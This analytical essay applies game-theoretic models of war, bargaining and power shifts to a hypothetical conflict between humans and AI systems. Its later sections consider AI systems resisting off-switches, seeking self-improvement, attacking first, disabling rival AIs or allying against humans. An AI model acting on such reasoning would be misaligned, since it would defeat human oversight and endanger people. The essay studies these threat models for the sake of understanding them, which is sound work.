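History has examples of both stages. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line, and Germany invaded through the part of the frontier the line did not cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was apparently a significant reason for leaving the gap. In 1944 the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy, so Germany had to defend many possible landing sites. Germany could have defended each site more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces, but if both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have been able to land enough troops to achieve their aims.

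#### Software, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about but the developers and users do not. Suppose a system has ten vulnerabilities, and each side finds some of them at random. If both sides find two, the attacker will have found, on average, 1.6 that the defender missed. If both find five, the average rises to 2.5. If both find eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if both find all ten, it is zero. Even an attacker with unlimited resources would have nothing to exploit if the defender had found all ten.

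Finding almost all of the vulnerabilities is much less useful. If the defender has found nine out of ten, an attacker with vast resources will find the tenth, and one may be enough. New software also adds vulnerabilities, so defenders' long-run advantage depends on whether they can find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones appear.

AI could let both attackers and defenders search far more software for vulnerabilities without hiring more people. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure which side this would help in the short run. More searching helps attackers as long as defenders still miss many vulnerabilities. But if automated tools tend to find the same vulnerabilities, defenders will more often find the ones that attackers would have used. This benefit to defenders might be smaller if AI systems had much better tools than humans, because they could find vulnerabilities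 that the humans' tools would miss.

In missile defence, by contrast, a defender can keep pace with an attacker and still end up in much greater danger. Suppose the defender has one interceptor for every missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 5 get through on average, and if it fires 1,000, 500 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding interceptors would eventually create a complete barrier, because the interceptors could obstruct or destroy one another. Drones may be better suited to forming one, since they can hover, coordinate closely and intercept several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it far from certain that large swarms would eventually favour defenders.

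Whether humans should care more about their share or their amount depends partly on the kind of attack they face. They would want few weak points and enough resources to cover them all. A party that spreads over more territory as it gets richer may never manage this, because it also has more places to defend. This is easier for the parent than for the philanthropist, because she can be satisfied with a small, densely defended territory. Still, humans would have to protect their food, water, power and bodies as well as their borders, and new technology could create kinds of attack that their existing defences do not cover.

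#### Is more defence always better?

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when the balance is intermediate, because they need expensive armies to keep the peace and any wars are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. These results cast doubt on the common view that states do worse the more the balance favours attackers.

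That last finding is not very reassuring for a party with a small share and satiable values. The parent would probably rather keep spending on arms in peacetime than fight a quick war that used few resources but that she was likely to lose. Judging by the model, though, making defence somewhat easier could leave both sides worse off if it only moves them from the extreme where attack is easiest to the middle of the range.

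*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that a technology's effect depends largely on how states use it and react to each other, so no technology has a fixed offense-defense balance. Defensive technologies such as anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilising, because a state that can stop its rival's missiles has less to fear from attacking first. The essay still describes some defensive work on AI and biotechnology as very promising, if people do it carefully and at sufficient scale.

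The missile example also shows how a weak party might protect itself without being able to win. A minimum deterrent is a force just large enough that an attacker should expect to lose at least as much as it gains. If AI systems could gain only 200 units by attacking, a 10% chance of losing 2,000 in return would be enough. Humans could create that risk with far less than half of all resources. Similarly, a few nuclear submarines that a rival can't find can help deter attacks on a state that would lose a conventional war.

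But a much richer rival can spend more on weakening the deterrent. Suppose humans have 10 missiles that would survive a first attack, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a missile. With one interceptor for each missile, at least one missile would almost certainly get through. With seven for each, the chance of that falls to about 7.5%. The rival might also spend its extra resources on finding the missiles before humans could launch them. A deterrent therefore makes safety depend less on share, but share still matters. The deterrent may even give the rival a new reason to attack, if destroying the missiles is worth more to it than the 200 units.

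### The paradox of power

The calculations with Tullock's formula assumed that both sides commit everything they have, but a rich party usually has better uses for most of its resources. If humans committed all their 200 units to a conflict and AI systems committed only 1% of their 19,800, or 198 units, humans would have a slight advantage.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer parties often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger fraction of their resources into conflict. The richer side improves its relative position only if the conflict is decisive enough. The paper uses this to explain, for example, why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

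A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one side has 70 units and the other has 30. Each divides its units between fighting and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to Tullock's formula with m at 1. Each side does best, given what the other does, by putting 25 units into fighting. That leaves 50 units in the pool, and each side gets 25. If the rich side put one more unit into fighting, it would gain about one percentage point of the pool, worth half a unit, but lose its half of the unit it no longer produced.

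Both sides lose units, but the poor side loses only 5 while the rich side loses 45. The effect is larger in the running example, where humans should spend all 200 of their units on fighting, while AI systems should spend 1,800 and put the other 18,000 into production. Humans then have a tenth of the fighting resources, so they get a tenth of the pool. That is 1,800 units, nine times what they started with, although they began with only 1% of all resources.

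The effect weakens as conflict becomes more decisive. In the same example, humans would get about 566 units if m were 2, and only about 164 if m were 4, which is less than they started with. But 566 is still far more than the 2 units humans could expect at m = 2 when both sides committed everything. They do better here because the rich side is reluctant to divert resources from production.

AI systems might not be this restrained, for several reasons. The model puts all production into the pool, so the poor side has a claim on the rich side's output from the start. Humans may have no comparable claim on factories they do not control. The model also covers only one round of conflict. If winning meant that AI systems would not have to fight again, it would be worth more to them than a larger share of one round's output, so they would have reason to commit more to fighting. Humans also could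 not put all 200 units into fighting, because they would need some of them for food.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. This is useful evidence that the paradox can occur among real people, since the participants could have ignored the incentives the theory describes. But experimenters choose the rules of such a contest, including how much an advantage in resources counts. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a given level of decisiveness than of how decisive a conflict with AI systems would be, or how much of their wealth those systems would be willing to spend on it.

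### Do relative resources predict who wins?

The evidence from disputes between states is weak. Political scientists usually measure relative military power with the capability ratio, which is one state's share of two states' combined capabilities and so resembles the share s in Tullock's formula. The underlying index includes population, energy use, steel production and military spending. But Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

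The resource data did contain useful information about who would prevail, but the standard ratio combined it badly. For example, a state with a large population and little steel may be in a very different position from one with a small population and a lot of steel, even if both have the same total score. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a different measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

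The disputes in the data are also an unusual sample. If a weak state can see that it would lose, it may give way before a dispute begins, as it would in Fearon's bargaining model. The disputes that do occur are more likely to be ones where the weak state had some hidden advantage or the strong one did not care much about winning. Resources could therefore be a poor predictor of who wins these disputes and still have a large effect on what states get without a fight.

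For AI, the study is more useful as a warning about measuring power than as a guide to the odds. We could not use a measure built from data on armies, steel and populations to weigh computing power against land, or robots against people. And if researchers struggle to combine even a few national statistics into a good measure of power, a claim that humans hold "1% of all resources" could make them seem much stronger or weaker than they are.

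One possible improvement is to count only the resources a party has left after meeting its basic needs. *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, describes such a measure, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It subtracts the minimum cost of keeping a country's population alive from the country's economic output, on the principle that states pay for food before guns or anything else. The political scientist Michael Beckley had made a related case in 2018 for measuring power by net rather than gross resources. On either approach, a poor country with a huge population can have a large economy and still be weak.

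Suppose humans need 60 units to stay alive. Before the change, they have 30 units to spare, and afterward they have 140. Their free resources have grown almost fivefold, although their total holdings have only slightly more than doubled. If AI systems had to spend half their units on electricity, repairs and replacement, humans would have about 1.4% of the free resources, compared with 1% of the total. If AI systems needed very little upkeep, the human share would be about 0.7%. Counting upkeep can therefore make humans look stronger or weaker, depending on how much AI systems need. If m is 2, the difference between a 0.7% and a 1.4% share would change humans' chance of winning by a factor of about four.

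The outcome of a war can be very different from what the apparent balance suggests. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on the most widely used index, and that most analysts expected a quick Russian victory when it invaded in February 2022. The attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later. At a five-to-one ratio, Tullock's formula would give the weaker side about a 17% chance of winning if m were 1, and about 4% if m were 2. We can't tell from one failed attack which figure is closer, especially since Ukraine also received help from other countries, which the ratio leaves out.

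Debs lists other wars between very unequal states, including the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939, the United States against Japan in 1941, and the United States against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. The stronger state had at least three times the weaker one's capabilities in each war, and 77 times in one of them. Large imbalances therefore do not always prevent war, but these examples don't show that weak states usually do well when they fight. Japan surrendered in 1945, and the Iraqi government fell within weeks in 2003.

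Debs explains such wars with a model in which the two sides fight or bargain twice. The strong side makes a harsh demand because it hopes to crush its opponent at once and avoid making concessions later. The weak side refuses because it hopes to survive the first battle, after which the strong side may lose interest and offer better terms. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who also studies wars that weak states win, emphasises strategy instead. He argues that the weak side does better when it avoids the kind of fighting the strong side has prepared for, as when it uses guerrilla warfare against a conventional army.

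Both explanations depend partly on a strong opponent becoming unwilling to continue a long war. Governments have often given up distant wars because their soldiers were dying and their voters had lost patience. AI systems might not have either problem. If they could replace lost machines cheaply and did not care how long a conflict lasted, surviving the first attack would help humans much less than it has helped weak states.

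## What happens while one side's share is falling?

The models so far mostly hold each side's strength fixed while they bargain. When one side is getting weaker, the two can end up at war even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a deal. This can happen because the side gaining strength cannot bind itself to keep today's terms, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

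Suppose two sides will divide 100 units today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight a war, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance tomorrow.

If the declining side fights today, it can expect 130 units (70% of 200, minus 10). Under peace, it could get at most all 100 of today's units. Tomorrow the rising side could expect 80 units from a war (90% of 100, minus 10), so it will concede no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 units to the declining side, which does better by attacking today.

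The war wastes 20 units that a deal could save. The rising side can expect only 50 units from a war today, so it would rather let the declining side have up to 150 of the 200 units. The declining side would accept anything above 130. Suppose the rising side offers 140, consisting of all 100 of today's units and 40 of tomorrow's. Tomorrow, keeping the promise would leave the rising side with 60 units, while breaking it would bring at least 80. The declining side can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the offer, even if the rising side is sincere today.

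In this example, nobody would fight tomorrow, but the declining side would have to accept 20 units or fewer. Fearon argues that a declining side fights a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. He gives the war over Kuwait as an example. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it was not going to invade the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over the American economy.

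Learning more about the other side may not help either. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that theorists had paid too much attention to wars that start because states misjudge each other. His example is Britain in 1939. For most of the 1930s, British leaders made concessions to Hitler while they were very uncertain about his aims. They became more willing to fight as they grew more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

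### How large and how fast

Not every decline leads to war. According to Powell, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, the rising side could expect 50 units from a war today and 80 from a war tomorrow. That increase of 30 exceeds the 20 units saved by avoiding war. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 30% instead of 10%, the increase would be only 10 units. The rising side could then credibly concede up to 40 units tomorrow, and peace would be worth as much as 140 to the declining side.

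The speed of a decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the two sides divide 100 units in each of three periods, and each side loses 20 units if they go to war. If the declining side's chance of winning drops from 70% to 10% after the first period, fighting at once is worth 190 units to it, and peace is worth at most 140. If the chance drops first to 40% and then to 10%, fighting at once is still worth 190, but peace can be worth up to 200, because in the second period the rising side is not yet strong enough to insist on more than half of what remains.

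A fall in the human share from 90% to 1% might be much more dangerous over two years than over a century. But even if the share falls slowly, the chance of winning can fall quickly when conflict is very decisive and the two sides are nearly equal.

Powell shows that the same condition applies to wars in which each side wants to strike first. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning 100 units, and that each side loses 10 units by fighting. Each side can then expect 55 units from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both 55. A side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed attacking first was a great advantage, they did not reason this way, and they had been at peace with the same weapons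 before then. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make a deal harder to find when there is already some other cause of war.

The historical record suggests that fear of decline can contribute to war, but it is hard to interpret. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, because at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

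Lists of wars also leave out the shifts of power that passed peacefully. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He added that the country might have a duty to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate cause of war, the high cost of an armed peace. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union built a large nuclear arsenal.

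### When a concession strengthens the other side

In the examples above, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree to. An agreement can also shift power itself if the two sides are bargaining over sources of power, so a party might refuse even a small concession. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there.

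*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory round after round. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory a state held in the previous round determines its chance of winning. If small transfers of territory change that chance only slightly, the two states never fight. The proposing state asks each time for as much as it can get without making the other better off fighting than conceding.

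This peace can be a disaster for the weaker side. Suppose one side holds 60 of 100 units and the other 40, the chance of winning follows Tullock's formula with m at 2, war costs almost nothing, and both sides value the next round half as much as the current one. The weaker side's holdings then shrink from 40 units to 37, 32, 26, 17, 7 and 1. Its chance of winning a war falls from 31% at the start to below 1% when it holds 7 units. If the two sides cared more about the future, the steps would be smaller, but the weaker side would still lose almost everything.

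When conflict is less decisive, the smaller side gains instead. With m at 0.5, a side that begins with 10 units rises to 18, 26 and 33, and eventually holds about half. Fearon finds more generally that nearly any starting point leads to a rough balance if additional territory raises the chance of winning only a little. If it raises the chance a lot, the side that starts out larger takes all or almost all of the other's territory.

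War becomes possible in this model when a small transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning, as control of a mountain pass might. Powell found that a small jump in the odds may not be enough if the side that has to concede also makes the proposals. If war destroys a fifth of everything and both sides are patient, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points to make war certain. In a dispute between humans and AI systems, a chip factory or an electricity grid might shift the odds this much, but ordinary land or money probably would not.

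The peaceful version may be more troubling for someone with absolute values. Humans could give up a little at a time, with each concession reasonable when they made it, and without a war they might not notice that they were losing. Since the total in Fearon's model is fixed, each concession reduces the amount they have as well as their share. Growth could offset some of these losses, as in the running example, but it would not stop the demands.

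### Humans as the declining side

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI systems. He means AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and together are roughly as powerful as humanity. If they were vastly more powerful than humanity, he thinks, bargaining models would no longer apply, just as they don't apply when people step on anthills.

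Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain strength quickly. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, which could produce the abrupt jumps that make Fearon's gradual concessions fail. And AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up this growth. Humans would then be the declining side in the example, with a reason to act while they still could, and AI systems that expected this might attack first.

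He also identifies two disputes in which any settlement would shift power. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want to be able to switch them off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would allow some of the shift in power that humans were trying to prevent. This seems too pessimistic if the shift is gradual, since Fearon's model shows that parties can bargain over sources of power without fighting. But if a small improvement could give an AI system an ability that nobody had predicted, humans could not know how much power they were conceding.

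The other causes of war that Goldstein discusses would make these disputes harder to settle. Humans and AI systems might disagree about who would win, because standard tests of AI ability are a poor guide to performance in a war and the two have never fought one. They might also struggle to keep a war limited. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or avoided using gas because each side had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

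The argument so far treats humans as a single decision-maker. Powell adds a reason why a government might choose war even when its country would do better with a settlement. Suppose a settlement would give a country 50 units but leave the ruling faction with only an even chance of staying in power. Whoever rules keeps 80% of what the country has, and the opposition gets 20%, so the faction can expect 25 units. A war would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake, and the country would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80. If victory would guarantee the faction's hold on power, the faction can expect 32 units from fighting, even though the country can expect only 40, less than the 50 it would get from settling. For the faction to do as well by settling, the other side would have to concede 64 units, but it would rather fight than concede more than 60. Goldstein also worries that leaders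 might blame AI systems for lost jobs and start a conflict with them as a distraction.

### The danger of trying to get ahead

A party whose share is falling might try to raise it again. But if the effort is visible and seems likely to work, its rivals become the declining side, with the same reason to attack early. For example, if humans started installing reliable off-switches in all powerful AI systems, any that wanted to avoid being switched off would have the strongest reason to resist before humans finished. Similarly, if humans halted AI development while they still could, they could protect their share, but AI systems that expected to grow stronger could see the halt as equivalent to a preventive attack.

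Human governments face the same danger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if the United States seemed likely to get very powerful AI well before anyone else. Some writers expect such AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely on everything that matters. Other governments might fear for their survival and attack first. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

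Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, and they note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack would be. But a rival government could attack merely because it believes the threat is real. It may also treat private companies as part of the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman ability at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

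*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States find ways to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. The usual ways for states to make promises believable work badly here. A government could stake its reputation on a public promise, but its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state with overwhelming power might no longer need anyone's good opinion. It could also spend a lot of money to show that it is serious, but an aggressive government would be willing to spend the same amount, because avoiding an attack now would let it dominate everyone later. Even a sincere promise might not survive a change of leaders, or the effect of great power on the leaders who made it.

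These difficulties are most severe if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. Real governments would be much less sure. In the original example, suppose the declining side thinks there is an even chance that its rival will grow stronger, and that otherwise the odds will stay as they are. Peace could then be worth up to 150 units to the declining side, compared with 130 for fighting at once. If its rival offered the best terms it credibly could, the declining side should keep the peace unless it was more than about 83% sure of the shift. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent war, and it might only have to last until the other countries caught up.

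### What could make a promise believable

Goldstein proposes slowing the change by capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. The three-period example shows why this could work even if AI systems eventually became just as strong. Governments would have to agree on a cap and check each other's compliance, and each would have a reason to cheat if it expected the others to. They would also need a good measure of capability, because a limit on computing power would not keep the shift in power gradual if some abilities still appeared suddenly.

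The rising side could also give away some of its future strength. If it transferred enough to keep the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow at 30%, peace could be worth up to 140 units to the declining side. The rising side would still get at least 60, more than the 50 it can expect from war. Fearon notes that European states did something similar when those that gained territory allowed others compensating gains. A country leading in AI could share its models or its chips. A stronger country might later take the chips back. Sharing models could be more credible because a country can't take a model back once the recipient has a copy, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities.

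A deposit could give the rising side a reason to keep its promise. In the example, it could gain up to 40 units by breaking its promise to hand over 40 tomorrow. If doing so meant losing a deposit worth more than 40, it would do better to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous, and the host would have to be able to act before the United States took the chips back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this arrangement is far outside what American policymakers would consider today.

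Other proposals would remove the option of attacking. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that refuse to help their own government threaten another country's survival, and weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. To trust such a guarantee, a rival would have to know that the systems it can inspect behave this way and that no others are hidden in a secret data centre. The first is difficult because developers still cannot make AI systems refuse reliably, and the second might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. The guarantee would also have to cover any new systems and weapons that the restricted systems helped to design. As a partial version, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that describe how their AI systems should behave, which would give rivals some evidence of intent.

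The deal would also be more likely to hold if the rising side did not want much more than it had been promised. If it had satiable values and 60 units nearly fulfilled them, it would have little reason to break the deal for another 20 or 40. AI systems with modest aims might be able to make credible promises where more ambitious ones could not. But humans would have to verify those aims and be confident that the systems would not change them or build successors that wanted more.

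AI might eventually give rival powers a way to enforce their agreements, which they have always lacked. Two governments could jointly train an AI system, inspect it, and give it control of enough weapons or money to punish whichever of them broke their agreement. Unlike a human institution, such a system might follow the same rules indefinitely, and it might be able to check secret military information without passing it on. Each government would need good evidence that the other had not sabotaged the system during training, but looking inside a model does not yet reliably show how it will behave. Enforcing an agreement between humans and AI systems this way would be even harder, because humans would be relying on one AI system to restrain others that might be better than humans at influencing it. If the enforcer were strong enough to hold every major power to its agreements, the future would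 no longer be multipolar in any ordinary sense.

Even perfect enforcement would only preserve the terms the parties had agreed to, and those terms would depend on their strength at the time. In the two-period example, a binding deal made today would give the declining side between 130 and 150 of the 200 units. If the two sides divided today's units evenly and left the rest until tomorrow, the declining side would get at most 70. A party with a falling share therefore has good reason to want reliable enforcement early, while its rivals still have reason to fear it.

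## What changes when there are many powers and not two?

The trade deal that state A turned down earlier would have raised A's holdings from 100 units to 110 and those of its only rival, B, from 100 to 130. A's share would have fallen from 50% to about 46%. If two more states hold 100 units each and take no part in the deal, A's share is 25% with or without it. If there are eight such states, the deal raises A's share from 10% to about 10.6%. B still gains three times as much as A, but A's share rises because the eight other states gain nothing.

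Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but finds that it matters much less when there are more than two. Grieco's formula shows this if we compare A's gain with the average gain of all the other states. If k, the sensitivity to the gap, is 1, the deal is worth −10 to A when B is the only other state, 5 when there are two others, and about 17 when there are nine. Refusing may also make A's position worse, because B could sign the deal with C instead. A would then have 100 units against B's 130 and C's 110, so a state that fears falling behind has a reason to sign.

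Snidal also finds that the concern does much less damage if the parties were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose two states get 4 units each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Each state then does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. If it cheated, it would get 1 unit less but end up 3 units ahead of the other, so it would cheat only if k were above a third. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would be tempted to cheat even if k were zero.

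Averaging over all the other states assumes they are equally dangerous. If B is A's neighbour and the other eight are far away, B's gains may worry A almost as much as if they were the only two states. Snidal concedes that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more central than the rest.

Mosher (2003) raises another objection in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now appear because old ones break up. Suppose A and its rival each have 100 units. The rival splits into two states with 50 each, and one of them signs a deal with A that gives both sides 10 units. A grows by 10% and its partner by 20%. Under these assumptions, concerns about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions even as the number of states grows.

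New AI powers might appear in a similar way, if people copy an existing system or divide it among several owners. Snidal's argument would apply to them only if they were also independent of one another, because copies of one system that always act together are a single power.

### Power in coalitions

With three or more parties, a party's power can be unrelated to its share of resources. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 units, and any group with a majority of the units gets its way. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, so the party with 2 units is as useful an ally as either of the others.

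The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures this kind of power. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A party's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it does so. Three parties can join in six orders. When they hold 49, 49 and 2 units, the second to join always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a third of the power.

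| Holdings | Needed to win | Largest party's power | Middle party's power | Smallest party's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | More than half | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50, 48, 2 | More than half | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 60, 38, 2 | More than half | All | None | None |
| 49, 49, 2 | At least two-thirds | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |

The smallest party holds 2 units throughout, but its power ranges from a third to zero. When one unit moves from one large party to the other, the small party loses half its power. If a second unit moves the same way, it loses the rest. The party with 38 units has no more power than the party with 2. The influence a small share brings therefore depends on how the others divide the remainder and on the rules for winning.

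This kind of counting suits votes in a body whose decisions bind everyone, such as one that allocates regions of space. It suits a war only if the larger coalition always wins, as in Lanchester's equations. In Tullock's formula, if two parties with 49 units each are fighting, a third party with 2 units gives the side it joins a 51% chance of winning when the decisiveness exponent, m, is 1, and 52% when m is 2. Even if m were 50, the chance would be only 88%, so the small party would be useful to its ally but hardly its equal. When the holdings are 60, 38 and 2, the index understates the small party's influence. The small party could not change the result of a vote, but if m is 2, its help in a war against the largest party would raise the middle party's chance of winning from about 29% to 31%.

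The index also treats every order of joining as equally likely. If the two large parties would always rather deal with each other than with the small one, the small party has no bargaining power.

A small party can be left vulnerable even if it picks the winning side. If the party with 2 units (C) helps one of the parties with 49 units (A) defeat the other (B), and they split B's units evenly, A ends up with 73.5 units and C with 26.5. C's holdings have grown thirteenfold, but A now has a majority and no longer needs an ally. C would need 48 of B's 49 units to equal A, and A has little reason to agree to that. A could promise to leave C alone, but that promise runs into the commitment problem again. C may be safest if A and B stay roughly equal and neither defeats the other.

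### Protection and partition

Weaker powers can combine against the strongest one, which political scientists call balancing. Balancing can protect a small power even if no other power cares about its welfare. Suppose three powers hold 45, 35 and 20 units of resources. If the strongest conquers the weakest without losses, it will have 65 units, almost twice as many as the middle power. The middle power therefore has a selfish reason to defend the weakest, and together they have 55 units against 45. An attacker also has to consider that a war with one rival may leave it exposed to another.

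But the two stronger powers could instead divide the weakest one's 20 units in proportion to what they already have, which would give them about 56 and 44. Both would be richer and their relative strength would stay the same, so the middle power would lose its reason to defend the weakest. Russia, Prussia and Austria did roughly this to Poland between 1772 and 1795, when they took its territory in three rounds and each power's gains partly offset the others'. By contrast, when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain entered the war, partly to stop Germany from dominating the continent, but German forces still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

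Other powers may not find a very small party worth protecting. In the running example, humans hold 200 of 20,000 units. If five equal AI powers hold the rest, each has 3,960, and one that seized everything humans had would grow by only about 5%. The other four would have little reason to risk a war over that, and each would prefer that another take the risk. Balancing does more to protect a party whose defeat would shift the balance of power, either because it is fairly large or because it controls something the others cannot do without.

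A small party also poses little threat, so a power might prefer it as an ally to a strong party that could later turn on it. This makes humans somewhat more attractive as partners than their share of resources suggests, although their weakness also means that a partner could abandon them with little loss.

### Whose side would AI systems take?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge, in a draft paper, that humans would be safer if several superintelligent systems shaped the future than if only one did. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned, and these can advocate for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that even unaligned systems might accept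 humans into a coalition, much as small states gain influence by joining larger ones.

The first part of this argument depends on each system's chance of being aligned being largely independent of the others'. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 65%. If all ten come from similar training methods, a flaw in those methods could make all of them unaligned, and the probability could be little better than 10%.

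One aligned system may not be enough either. If ten equal AI powers share the 19,800 units and one of them is aligned with humans, it and the humans together have about 11% of all resources. With m = 2, they would have only about a 1.5% chance of winning against the other nine acting together. The aligned system helps mainly if the other nine are divided, so it is important to know what would divide them.

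AI systems might side with one another because they share interests that humans do not. Most might want humans to lose the ability to switch them off, and most might want the legal right to own property. Systems with similar training might also predict one another more easily than they could predict a human government.

Shared interests of this kind have not usually prevented rivalry among humans, though. All governments want to stay in power, and they still fight one another. Two AI systems that both want as much energy and computing power as possible are competitors, and each could be a much greater danger to the other than humans are. An AI system trained to serve a company or government might also stay loyal to it. The main conflict could then be between two blocs, each containing both humans and AI systems. None of this is strong evidence, since nobody has observed independent AI powers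 choosing allies, but it suggests that assuming a single contest between humans and AI leaves out many possible outcomes.

Having many powers also brings a danger that a single ruler would not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans could be a "civilian casualty" of long wars among AI systems, even if many of the systems were on their side. They concede that a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer if such conflict were likely enough. A party with satiable values might find this choice particularly hard, because both options risk the modest amount it needs.

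It is also uncertain whether there would be many AI powers for long. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first system capable of attacking tries to disable all its rivals. It succeeds unless the second system has a defence ready, so several powers survive only if

attack time > lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second system is ready with 12 days to spare. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second system can't prepare a defence in time. The time a system needs to become powerful doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

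Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences, and that the lag will be longer than the attack time. In their model, either would be enough to leave one power in charge, which makes the future they consider safer for humans look rather fragile. But they note that the lag shortens as more developers compete, and the model assumes that an attack succeeds completely against a rival with no defence.

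### Whose share is "humanity's share"?

So far we have treated humans as one party, but they are not. Suppose humans hold 60 of 100 units and a united group of AI systems holds 40. If a majority of units decides the outcome, united humans have all the power. If the humans are instead two hostile states with 30 units each, any two of the three parties can win, so the AI systems' power rises from zero to a third, even though humans still hold 60% of the units. Division among AI systems can help united humans in the same way. Humans with 40 units would have a third of the power against two rival AI powers with 30 each, but none if the AI powers merged.

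A human state might well prefer an AI ally to a human rival. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the people of Tlaxcala first fought him and then joined him against the Aztecs, whom they had been fighting for much longer. Knowing the native peoples' total share of the continent's resources would not have helped the Tlaxcalans or the Aztecs.

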